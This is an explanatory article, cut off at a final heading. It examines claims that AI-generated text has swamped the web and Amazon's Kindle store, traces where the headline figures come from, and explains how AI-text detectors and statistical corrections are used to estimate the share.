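# Has AI-generated text swamped the web and the bookshops? How to measure it and what the evidence shows

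## What is claimed, and why AI text is published in bulk

AI-generated text is text whose wording comes mostly from a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of writing to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. A person can ask for a product review, a news item or a whole novel and have it in seconds or minutes, at a price that depends on the number of words. OpenAI made this available to anyone with a browser when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some people have since used such programs to publish faster than any human writer could.

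The complaint that machine-written text has swamped the web and the bookshops usually takes one of three forms. The first is that AI would produce 90% of online content by 2026, a figure that people credit to Europol, the European Union's police agency. The second is that AI now writes half of all new articles on the web, which goes back to a count by the search-marketing firm Graphite, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. The third concerns Amazon. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, described AI books as flooding online marketplaces and cited, among other things, a detection company's finding that 63% of a sample of recent religion titles were probably machine-written.

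Graphite and the detection company based their figures on actual counts. Graphite took its articles from Common Crawl, a public archive whose software follows links around the web and stores copies of the pages it reaches. According to Axios, the archive holds over 300 billion pages gathered over 18 years and adds three to five billion each month. Most studies of the whole web use it because nothing else of that size is open to everyone. However, some sites with paywalls block it. People presumably write most of what those sites sell, so a sample from Common Crawl may understate the share written by people.

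Nobody counted anything to arrive at the 90%.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Europol's *Facing reality?* is a report on deepfakes, which are fabricated video, images or audio of people saying or doing things they never did. It was published on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*. The report cites unnamed experts' estimate that "as much as 90 %" of what is online "may be synthetically generated by 2026". "Synthetic" covers anything that AI has generated or manipulated, so read literally, the estimate would include a photograph retouched with AI. The footnote cites Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, with no page number, as the source of the estimate, rather than the more than 80 law enforcement experts Europol had consulted in workshops on future trends.

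Schick, who writes and consults on technology and politics, made narrower versions of the forecast than Europol's. In an article for the accountants' body ICAEW, she reported that some experts expected 90% of online *video* to be synthetic within five to seven years, though she said this might be "ambitious". Counted from 2020, that means 2025 to 2027, which may be how Europol arrived at 2026. She also said five to seven years in a February 2021 interview with the marketing consultant Schaefer (2021), published as *The hope and peril of synthetic content*. When he reminded her that an expert in her book expected the change in three to five years, she replied that experts debate it. By April 2021, in the podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, the forecast had become up to 90% of *audiovisual* content by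 the end of the decade, which she called "a really punchy stat".

It isn't clear who the experts were, but at least one person selling the technology held a similar view at the time. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, recalls predicting in about 2020 that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. He runs Synthesia, an AI video company that Schick has advised, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*. This doesn't show that he was her source, but it does suggest how such numbers spread. Riparbelli now concedes that it is "hard to measure where we are exactly".

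As other people repeated the forecast, they dropped its qualifications. Elgan, in *How ‘synthetic media’ will transform business forever*, credits Schick's book with estimating that 90% of *all* online content may be synthetic within four years. Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI* credits the same book with a forecast of over 90% by 2030. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted Europol's "may be" correctly, but the headline changed it to "will be". Axios left out "as much as". In September 2026, less than four months before the deadline, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) was still discussing the 90% figure as something that might be coming.

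This forecast is a poor source for claims about articles and books, though it could still come true by luck. It began as a guess about video, and Schick told Wiblin that she concentrated on audiovisual media because people read less.

### How self-publishing on Amazon works

Most of the suspect books come out through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service. An author uploads a manuscript and a cover, chooses a price and some categories, and the book goes on sale without an editor having read it. The service is free. Amazon offers authors 35% or 70% of the list price of an e-book, and up to 60% on print sales, according to its *Earn more with us*. Authors don't need to keep printed copies in stock, because Amazon prints each one when a customer orders it.

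Kindle Unlimited, by contrast, is a subscription service. Readers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many of the enrolled books as they like, and Amazon divides a monthly fund among the authors according to pages read. To make pages comparable across genres and devices, Amazon has counted them in a standard layout since July 2015, according to an announcement carried by BroadwayWorld. Written Word Media, which tracks the fund, gives $58.1 million for June 2025 and a rate of $0.004303 a page. Dividing the fund by the rate gives about 13.5 billion pages read that month. Amazon's *Why Enroll in KDP Select?* put authors' earnings for June 2026 at $67.0 million.

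Under this arrangement, an author earns money when a reader turns pages, even if the reader is a bot or someone who would never have bought the book. Because all the authors draw on one fund, each page a bot "reads" takes a little money from the others.

### Nineteen "legit" books

On Monday 26 June 2023, the self-published author Caitlyn Lynch looked at Amazon's top 100 teen and young adult contemporary romance e-books. "I can see 19 actual legit books," she wrote on Twitter (quoted in Dataconomy, 2023). She said the rest were AI nonsense put there for click farming, in which bots page through books to collect Kindle Unlimited money. Reporters looked the next afternoon and saw dozens of books that they too took for AI output, including *Apricot bar code architecture* and *Ma La Er snorted scornfully*, according to Vice's *AI-Generated Books of Nonsense Are All Over Amazon's Bestseller Lists*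 (2023). By Wednesday morning nearly all of them had dropped off the list, though Amazon still sold them.

Lynch had good reason to raise the alarm, because something had plainly gone wrong with the chart. But her remark soon became a statistic. GovTech's *How did AI bots break Amazon?* did the subtraction and reported that the "remaining 81" appeared to be the work of AI.

Nobody had tested the 81 books. Lynch was judging by what she could see on a bestseller page. Odd titles and irrelevant covers are evidence of junk, but they don't show whether AI wrote it. The Daily Dot's reporter found that the sample pages were incoherent, that several books shared a plot summary, and that many resembled the martial-arts fantasy popular on East Asian web-novel sites. The reporter concluded, more cautiously than Lynch, that the books were either AI-generated or cheap translations imported in bulk. The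 lines that Vice quotes from *Apricot bar code architecture*, about black lace pajamas that are all wet, read more like bad machine translation than like the bland, fluent prose ChatGPT was producing in 2023. The Daily Dot also reported that many of the books had gone unnoticed for a couple of months before suddenly climbing the rankings, and thought their readers were probably bots.

If so, the chart showed how many books somebody had pushed up it that week, not what share of teen romance AI had written or what teenagers were reading. It was also only one of a great many charts. People noticed it because it looked wrong, and the same count two days later would have given a quite different answer. Lynch also predicted that the payment per page would halve. With a fund of fixed size, that would require the junk to draw as many page reads as all other books together. At the volume of June 2025,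 bots would have to generate another 13.5 billion page reads a month.

### Why bulk publishing pays

Companies were publishing cheap material in bulk before ChatGPT. According to *After One-Click Video* (2026), content farms were choosing topics by advertising price and writing from templates more than ten years ago, and one such company was listed on the stock exchange. Those companies had to pay writers. Language models remove most of that cost, and the income still comes from advertising on web pages, page reads in Kindle Unlimited, and sales of e-books and print-on-demand paperbacks.

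A small example shows how much this changes. The costs in it are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The income side rests on the page rate above and on ScribeCount's *Kindle Unlimited*, which puts a typical novel at 250 to 350 of Amazon's standard pages. Take 300. One complete reading then earns

300 × $0.0043 = $1.29,

and a book that cost *C* dollars to produce breaks even after *C* / 1.29 complete readings. Suppose that a machine-written novel costs $10, cover included. Eight readers pay for it. Suppose instead that a ghostwriter charges $2,000. Now it takes about 1,550.

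The difference grows when someone publishes a hundred books without knowing which will sell. Suppose 95 sell no copies and the other five sell 200 each. The publisher earns $1.29 a copy, or $1,290 in total. If a machine wrote the books, they cost $1,000 and made a profit of $290. If ghostwriters wrote them, they cost $200,000. A publisher using the machine doesn't need to judge which books are worth publishing, which mostly explains why there are so many bad ones.

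The example leaves out the publisher's time and the cost of promotion, which can easily wipe out the profit. Willison quotes the journalist Constance Grady, who reported that garbage e-books make little money, that a publisher can lose money on one priced at $0.99, and that the real money comes from selling courses on how to make them. The royalty rates are consistent with her report. At 35%, a 99-cent sale brings in 35 cents, so even the book that cost $10 to produce needs 29 buyers to break even, and a modest advertising budget would multiply that number several times.

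One way round the problem is to use an audience that somebody else has built. The day after Marie Arana published *LatinoLand*, a history that had taken her years, she found a "summary" of it directly below her own book on Amazon, she told NPR for *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books*. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, compiled a list of children's biographies of famous people that it suspected AI had written. Readers already want books about famous people, and chatbots have plenty of biographical material to reuse. Some of the publishers were paying Amazon for "Sponsored" placement, so they evidently expected to earn the money back. Amazon had removed 198 of the books by the time Indicator published. Removal may come too late to matter. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild told NPR that by the time Amazon finds such books, the sellers have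 made some money and moved on.

Other bulk publishers want real readers. The romance novelist who uses the name Coral Hart generated an entire book in 45 minutes during a video interview with the *New York Times*, according to 爱范儿's *AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了* (2026). The *Guardian*, quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), reported that by November 2026 she had produced 370 novels with AI since the start of 2025, under 21 pen names, and earned "high six figures". If that means $600,000 to $1 million, and all of it came from the books (she also teaches courses), each novel brought in roughly $1,600 to $2,700. At $1.29 a reading, that is well over a thousand complete readings per novel. She argues that Kindle Unlimited gives her no reason to publish books that people abandon after a few pages. She is only one person, and unusually successful,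 but her case shows that mass-produced books can find readers.

Amazon requires people who publish through KDP to tell the company whether AI generated their text. In September 2023 it also capped uploads at three books a day per author, which still allows more than a thousand a year. *Advertising with AI* attributes the cap to the pace at which machine-written titles were arriving.

### Four questions in one

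The claim that AI text has "swamped" the web or the Kindle store can mean any of four things: that there is a lot of it, that people see a lot of it, that it displaces what people write, or that it is bad. Some of these can be true when others are false. A hundred thousand pages that no search engine shows to anyone add to the amount of AI text but hardly affect what people see. In June 2023, by contrast, a few dozen books took over the romance chart, a page that shoppers look at, though they were a negligible addition to Amazon's stock.

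Which question matters depends on who is asking. Readers mostly care about what they see. An author in Kindle Unlimited cares about whether AI books displace hers, and she can lose income to books that none of her customers have ever opened. Companies that train language models have reason to worry about the quantity of AI text even if no one reads it, because researchers fear that models trained on too much of it will deteriorate.

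People looking at the same market disagree about whether AI text is bad, partly because they value different things. FlowingData summarizes a *New York Times* report on two business school professors who studied Amazon's e-books. The professors found that customers rated AI-assisted books lower than human-made ones, but they still considered AI's arrival a good thing because the books were selling, if modestly. Literary quality was not their main concern. Jane Friedman, a publishing analyst, found books on Amazon that carried her name but that she had not written. She told NPR that they damaged her reputation, and that damage did not depend on how many other AI books Amazon sold.

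The answers to all these questions depend on what counts as an AI text, which studies have defined in very different ways.

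## Deciding what to count

To estimate what percentage of the web or the Kindle store is AI text, researchers have to choose a unit to count, such as the page or the book, and a rule for calling a unit AI. They also have to decide what the percentage is a share of, such as everything published last month or everything online today, and whether pages with more readers should count for more. Two competent teams can make these choices differently and publish figures that differ tenfold without either making a mistake.

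### Pages, articles, sites and books

Suppose a newspaper's site has 1,000 pages, all written by people, and two content farms have ten pages each, all written by AI. AI then wrote 2% of the pages (20 of 1,020) and 67% of the sites (two of three).

On the real web, too, a small share of sites holds a large share of the pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ranked web domains by how many other domains link to them and how important those linking domains are. In August 2026 the lowest-ranked 99% of domains held only about 70% of the pages. A count of sites is therefore almost entirely a count of small, obscure ones, and the paper's estimates of AI text are highest for those sites.

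It isn't always obvious what the unit is. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, report that about 35% of newly published "websites" were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They tested the longest paragraph on one page from each site and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Taking one page per site is a reasonable way to stop huge sites from dominating the sample. But readers will probably take "35% of new websites" to mean sites written entirely by AI, which testing one paragraph per site can't establish.

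Forum threads are hard to classify for a similar reason. Visokay and colleagues treat each thread as a single page, so their result can't show which commenters used a chatbot.

### Where to draw the line

Most studies rely on a detector, software that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Researchers still have to decide how to use its estimates.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used a Pangram detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The score describes the page as a whole, so 0.2 doesn't mean AI wrote a fifth of the words. A higher threshold would have given a lower percentage, but Pew chose 0.2 because it brought the results close to those of a commercial Pangram detector, which sorts texts into named categories.

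Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counts an article as AI-generated if it contains more AI text than human text. Graphite used three commercial detectors that classify text differently, and averaged their results. With Pangram, it counted AI-assisted text as AI text. Copyleaks has no category for assisted text. GPTZero gives each article a single label, and Graphite counted "Mixed" as AI. These differences probably had little effect, because GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of the articles as mixed and Pangram found assisted text in 1.9%.

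For books, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, tested Amazon's previews, which are about the first 1,000 words, and classified a whole book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, tested complete books. Their detector divides a text into consecutive stretches, called windows, and labels each one. A book has "substantial" AI text if the detector labels more than 25% of its windows as something other than human-written, and "light" AI text if it labels at least one window that way but no more than 25%.

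*New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) reported Amazon's disclosure rule that September. The rule depends on how the author used AI. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell the company if an AI tool created the text, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", but not if they wrote the text themselves and used a tool to edit or error-check it. The rule also covers images and translations, and it sets no minimum, so it applies to a cookbook written entirely by a person if AI generated the cover image.

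To see how much these rules differ, suppose a chatbot wrote 24,000 words of the later chapters of an 80,000-word novel, or 30% of the book. The human author wrote the rest, including chapter one. Assume that the detectors make no mistakes.

| Source | Unit | What counts as AI | The imagined novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Web page | Detector score of 0.2 or more | Not applicable: the rule is for web pages, and 30% of the words doesn't translate into a score |
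| Graphite | Web article | More AI text than human text | Not applicable, though 30% would fall short |
| Reimers and Waldfogel | Book, judged by a 1,000-word preview | Any AI text in the preview | Human |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Book, judged by its full text | More than 25% of windows not labelled human | Substantial AI text |
| Amazon KDP | Book, including cover and images | An AI tool created the content, however heavily the author edited it; AI assistance is exempt | The author must disclose it |

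If the chatbot had instead written only the novel's first chapter, 5,000 words or about 6% of the book, Reimers and Waldfogel would classify the book as AI, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would move it down to "light". The author would still have to disclose the AI text to Amazon. Judging a book by its preview can therefore err in either direction, missing books that turn to AI later and classifying as AI those that used it only at the start.

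The exact threshold matters more in some studies than in others. Only 4.94% of the books that Reimers and Waldfogel tested were classified as part AI and part human, so a stricter rule would barely have changed their total. Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20.0% of their books and light AI text in another 17.1%, so counting any AI text at all would have nearly doubled their figure, to 37.1%. The two samples cover different kinds of books, which may explain some of the difference. The detector also has many more chances to find an AI passage, or to flag a human one by mistake, in a full novel than in a preview.

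Amazon's rule differs from the others in a more basic way, because it depends on whether AI produced the draft. An author who generates a draft has to disclose it even if she then rewrites every sentence and leaves little for a detector to flag. If she writes the draft herself and has a chatbot polish every sentence, she doesn't have to disclose anything, though a detector may well label the result AI-assisted. Even if every author were honest, Amazon's disclosures and a detector study would therefore identify different books. Outsiders can't compare the two because Amazon doesn't show the disclosures to customers.

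The term "AI-generated" can mislead as easily as the percentages. Visokay and colleagues use it for text that a model wrote or revised, so their estimate for the web, about 24% of pages in August 2026, includes pages that people wrote and a model then edited. The headline "AI wrote a quarter of the web" would misstate that estimate.

### New pages and all pages

Suppose a small web has 1,000 pages, all written by people. This year its users add 100 pages, and AI writes half of them. AI has then written 50% of the new pages but 4.5% of all pages (50 out of 1,100).

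Both figures are right, but they change differently over time. If the users keep adding 100 pages a year, half of them AI, and nobody deletes anything, then after ten years AI accounts for 500 of 2,000 pages, or 25%. AI's share of new pages has stayed at 50%, while its share of all pages has risen more than fivefold. So when one study finds that AI's share has levelled off and another finds that it is still climbing, both may be right.

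In Pew's study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of the English-language pages they sampled from July 2026, but in over a third of those that carried a date after ChatGPT's release.

Studies also differ in what they count as "new." For Graphite, it means published in a particular quarter. For Pew, it means published at any time since November 2022, which includes months when few people were using chatbots to write web pages. Dolezal and colleagues date a page by when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first stored a copy. A page that the Archive's software takes three years to find is therefore counted as new at that age, which would tend to lower the AI share.

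### Counting readers instead of items

So far every page has counted once. To measure exposure, the share of what people see that is AI text, each page has to be weighted by its views. Suppose that in the small web above, each human page gets ten views and each AI page gets one. The 1,050 human pages then get 10,500 views and the 50 AI pages get 50, so AI pages account for 50 of 10,550 views, or about 0.5%.

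The same 50 pages have now produced 50%, 4.5% and 0.5%. Weighting can also raise the figure. If each AI page drew ten times as many views as a human one, AI pages would get 32% of the views while making up only 4.5% of the pages. Something similar happened on Amazon's teen romance chart in June 2023.

Nobody outside the large technology companies has view counts for the whole web, so researchers use substitutes. Visokay and colleagues weight each site by PageRank, a link-based score that can be read as the share of time a person would spend there if they clicked on links at random forever. Across their whole study, the best-connected sites held 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of this person's time. Real people arrive from search engines, apps and messages from friends, so the score is better evidence of a site's prominence than of its readership.

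Readership is easier to estimate for books, because people buy them. Chakrabarty and colleagues had daily sales figures, and the 20% of books with substantial AI text accounted for only 12.1% of sales. Reimers and Waldfogel counted customer ratings and found an average of 5.9 for each AI book and 81.9 for each human one. Part of that gap exists because the human books had generally been on sale longer and had more time to collect ratings.

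### How a sample can mislead

A study can make all four choices sensibly and still draw its items from an unrepresentative source. Common Crawl misses the paywalled sites that block it, as well as pages behind logins and inside apps. Suppose its archive holds 1,000 pages, 250 of them AI-generated, and paywalled news sites hold another 250 pages, all written by people. The AI share is 25% in the archive but 20% overall. Social media is also largely missing, but the direction of that error is harder to determine because we can't assume that people wrote the missing posts.

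Researchers remove pages too. Visokay and colleagues kept only the 58% of captured pages that had at least 500 characters of main text, since detectors are unreliable on short passages. If they had kept the rest and counted them all as human, their 24% would have dropped to roughly 14%. They were right to exclude those pages, because many have hardly any text. But their figure therefore describes only pages with a fair amount of text, and most people who quote it will apply it to the whole web.

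Missing dates make it hard to study new pages. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, and warns that these are not a random subset. If hardly any pages from before ChatGPT contain AI text, then AI text can appear in 10% of all pages and 35% of new pages only if new pages make up about 29% of the total (0.29 × 35% ≈ 10%). If new pages are more common than that, undated new pages must contain less AI text than dated ones, and 35% is too high for new pages in general.

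Graphite also requires a date and markup that identifies the page as an article. Publishers who want search traffic, including content farms, have good reason to add both, so the sample may contain more content farm pages than a random selection of new writing would.

Another way to get a bad sample is to test only the categories that prompted the complaint. Reimers and Waldfogel found that monthly releases of travel e-books grew about ninefold between 2022 and 2025, while releases overall roughly tripled. Travel was also among the categories with a high AI share, and comics and graphic novels had the lowest. Somebody who notices a lot of suspicious travel guides and tests a few hundred of them will get an alarming figure, which may be accurate for travel guides but is weak evidence about comics. The 63% that a detection company found among recent religion titles has the same limit. Reimers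 and Waldfogel avoided the problem by sampling all 30 of Amazon's categories and weighting each by its number of releases.

Filtering the sample can also lower the measured AI share. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that never ranked better than about 1.5 million in Amazon's sales rankings, meaning those that had sold almost nothing. That makes sense in a study of sales, but if these books are more often machine-written, as the ratings suggest, the AI share of all books on offer is higher than the 20% they found.

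Some widely shared evidence has no denominator. Users of Goodreads, a site where readers review books, keep public lists of titles they consider "AI slop". Even a list of 5,000 titles would be only 0.05% of the e-books Amazon gained between 2020 and 2025, which number about ten million. The true share could be far higher, because nobody has checked most of the books, and the people who compile these lists don't record the books they checked and judged not to be AI-generated. A list can get longer because there are more AI books or because more people are looking for them. Indicator's list of suspect children's biographies doesn't give a percentage either.

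### A checklist for headline figures

"AI now writes half of new articles" is much longer when written out in full. Among English-language articles in Common Crawl that have a publication date, article markup and at least 100 words, about half of those published in early 2026 contained more AI text than human text, according to the average of three detectors, with every article counting equally however many people read it. Any headline figure should survive the same treatment:

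- What did the researchers count, and did they examine all of it or only an excerpt?
- How much AI text did an item need before they called it AI, and did editing by AI count?
- Is the figure a share of new items or of all items? If new, since when?
- Which items had no chance of getting into the sample?
- Did somebody pick the category because it already looked bad?
- Does each item count once, or in proportion to its readers or buyers?
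- If the headline gives a number instead of a percentage, how many items did people check to find them?

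## Detecting AI text and correcting for the detector's mistakes

Few web pages are labelled as written by a person or a language model, so researchers use detectors that infer it from the wording. These detectors make mistakes. If people had written all of the three billion or more pages that Common Crawl adds each month, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of them as AI-written would flag at least 30 million. Researchers can still estimate the overall share of AI text without finding the wrong flags, as long as they know how often the detector makes them.

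### Classifiers trained on labelled texts

A classifier is a program that learns to sort items into categories from labelled examples. Most studies of the whole web rely on one made by Pangram Labs, a company in Brooklyn. Emi and Spero (2024) explain how they trained an early version in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They started with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, which people had almost certainly written. For each document they used, they had a language model write a counterpart on the same topic and of the same length. For a two-star review of a restaurant, they asked for another two-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the classifier might have learned to distinguish reviews from essays instead of human writing from AI writing.

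The classifier soon stopped improving because most of the examples were too easy. Emi and Spero therefore ran it on more of the human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI, generated a counterpart for each, and retrained it on the enlarged set. They repeated this until it no longer helped. The share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI, called the false-positive rate, fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on documents they had set aside for testing.

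Open Pangram, a version that anyone can download, estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had language models edit human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. They then trained a model to predict that difference from the edited version alone. The score from 0 to 1 in Pew's study comes from this model.

A classifier can make mistakes on text unlike its training examples. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, their classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron as AI-generated. After they added most of those emails to the training data, it made no mistakes on the 1,000 they held back.

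### Scoring how predictable the wording is

Another kind of detector needs no labelled examples. It runs a text through a language model and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because language models mostly pick likely words, while people pick unlikely ones more often.

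Unfortunately, perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer puts together words that rarely occur together, so its perplexity is high even though a machine wrote it. Binoculars, the method that the paper introduces, corrects for this by using two language models:

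score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

The numerator measures how hard the actual words were for one model to predict. The denominator, cross-perplexity, measures how hard the other model's choices at the same points would have been to predict, on average. An unusual subject raises both, so dividing one by the other largely cancels its effect.

In an invented example, a machine's text about cooking has a log perplexity of 2.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.5. Both values are 2.5 for a person's text about cooking, and they are 3.2 and 4.0 for the machine's capybara text. On perplexity alone, the capybara text looks the most human of the three. The Binoculars scores are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 sorts all three correctly. In practice, researchers set the threshold to match the false-positive rate they are willing to accept, as *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*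 (2024) explains.

Emi and Spero point out that methods of this kind fail on human-written documents that language models were trained on, such as the Declaration of Independence, because a model can predict those almost word for word.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate the AI share of a collection without judging any single text. Weixin Liang and colleagues developed the best-known way to do this and published its current version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, in a study of scientific papers. Their method relies on language models using some words far more often than people do.

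As a simplified example with one word, suppose "delve" appeared in 0.2% of scientific abstracts before ChatGPT, and appears in 4.2% of abstracts that a language model has written or revised. Suppose also that it appears in 1.0% of all abstracts this year. That figure would be 0.2% if language models had written or revised none of this year's abstracts, and 4.2% if they had written or revised all of them. It is a fifth of the way from 0.2% to 4.2% (0.8 of 4.0 points), so language models wrote or revised about 20% of the abstracts.

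As a test of any one abstract, the word is nearly useless, since it would miss about 96% of the AI ones. It still gives the right total. The full method does the same with many words at once. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) writes the mixture as

D = (1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the pattern of words in human documents, Q the pattern in AI-modified ones, D the pattern in the whole collection, and α the AI share. The researcher looks for the α that fits best. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), which applies the method to abstracts of US research grants, also works out how much each word contributes to the result, so that readers can check whether the signal comes from plausible words.

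The method assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have stayed much the same. Nobody can observe what scientists would have written without ChatGPT, as *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) acknowledges, so researchers have to extrapolate from earlier years. That is reasonable for abstracts in one field but would be much riskier for the web, where the mix of sites and subjects keeps changing.

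Detection also does not easily separate AI writing from AI editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and language models revised the same essays, and found that the models replaced many more of the original words. GPT-5-mini shifted the vocabulary nearly three times as far as people did. An abstract that a scientist wrote and a chatbot polished will therefore count towards the AI share.

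### Correcting the flagged share

The same arithmetic works for a detector. It needs the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, which is the share of AI texts that the detector correctly flags. The flags on a collection come from two places: AI texts that the detector caught, and human texts that it flagged by mistake. So

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

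Solving for prevalence, the true AI share, gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72% flags 100 of 1,000 pages. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the prevalence is

(10 − 1) / (72 − 1) = 12.7%.

AI wrote about 127 of the pages. The detector caught 91 of them and wrongly flagged nine human ones. If the false-positive rate is 4.5%, the prevalence is

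(10 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5) = 8.1%.

Now 41 of the 100 flags are mistakes. Raising the false-positive rate by 3.5 points has moved the estimate from well above the flagged share to below it.

The false-positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. If the detector had flagged half the pages, the two false-positive rates would have given similar estimates, 69% and 67%. The sensitivity would have mattered far more, since raising it from 72% to 95% would have lowered the estimate to 52%. By contrast, *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found AI text in only 105 of 32,516 reports that financial analysts issued in 2023 and 2024, or about 0.3%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would flag about that many reports even if none contained AI text.

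The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 36.3% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 40% of a set of pages. The corrected prevalence is 39 / 35.3, or 110%. Even if AI had written every page, the detector should have flagged only 36.3% of them. Unless the sample is so small that chance could explain the result, the error rates don't fit the material. Either the detector catches a larger share of AI text on these pages than it did in testing, or it wrongly flags a far larger share of human text. A negative result is a similar warning. But a plausible result, such as 12.7% or 8.1%, doesn't show that the rates are right.

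### Testing a detector on pages from before ChatGPT

Researchers can find a detector's false-positive rate for web pages by running it on pages that Common Crawl saved before capable chatbots existed. People wrote nearly all of those pages, so nearly every page the detector flags as AI-generated is a false positive.

Bestvater and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. The rate already varied by type of site in early 2021, when it was about 1.1% on .com addresses and 0.4% on .gov, according to Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains*.

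Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test set. It then flagged 4.5% of English pages from 2019 to 2021 and 28.5% of bilingual pages, meaning those with English and at least one other language. Bilingual pages make up about a quarter of the pages they study, so errors on them alone would add about seven percentage points to an uncorrected estimate of the share of AI text on the web. The errors also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was often reacting to a site's template rather than to anything its authors wrote.

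To check whether some of those old pages really contained machine-written text, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The same company makes both detectors, so the check isn't fully independent, but it makes early AI text a very unlikely explanation for Open Pangram's flags.

The same open model flagged about 1% of old English-language pages in one study and 4.5% in the other. The rates differ because the researchers chose their thresholds in different ways, and because Visokay and colleagues oversampled the most prominent sites, where the false-positive rate was highest (7.9%). A detector therefore has no single false-positive rate to put into the formula. Researchers have to measure it on the kind of pages they are studying, with the settings they are using. Many don't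 correct for errors at all. In Visokay and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, Pew and Dolezal and colleagues corrected for neither kind of error, and Graphite corrected only for false positives.

To measure a detector's sensitivity, researchers need texts that they know a language model wrote. Old pages don't work for this because they contain almost no AI text. On RAID, a large public collection of AI-written texts, Open Pangram caught 72%. On a collection in other languages it caught only 36.3%, while Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts. If a detector with 36.3% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flagged 10% of a sample, the true prevalence would be about 25%.

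The estimate also depends on which texts are used to test the detector. Visokay and colleagues left out one collection because Open Pangram had been trained on its training portion and scored almost perfectly on it. Including it would have raised the detector's apparent sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimate of AI text by about a fifth.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the estimate

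Putting single numbers into the formula hides how uncertain they are. Visokay and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model to estimate the prevalence and both error rates together. The old pages show which false-positive rates are plausible for each kind of page, and the test collections do the same for sensitivity. A computer then draws 8,000 combinations of values, more often drawing those that fit the evidence better. Each combination gives a prevalence for the web, and for August 2026 the middle 95% of these run from 22.9% to 24.4%. Where the test collections give different sensitivities, the combinations vary more, which widens the range.

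The model also allows the error rates to change once after 2021, since newer language models write differently and the web has changed. The estimate depends on this assumption more than its narrow range suggests. When the researchers held the error rates fixed, the estimate rose to 27.7%, though this version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. If a detector flags more pages each year, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be making more mistakes on human text, and the number of flags alone doesn't show which. The low end of the pilot's range is hard to believe, because it would mean human writing had become much more likely to trigger the detector within a few years, but the pilot data couldn't rule it out. The researchers say that their final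 figure depends on the assumption of a single change.

They also ran Binoculars on the English and bilingual pages as a second opinion. Its false alarms were unrelated to Open Pangram's, which makes it a useful check. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same old pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On recent pages, Binoculars agreed with only 8% to 13% of Open Pangram's flags, although it had caught between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the test collections. Either Binoculars misses most of the AI text on real web pages or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. The model's results match the first explanation, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

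### How accurate the detectors are

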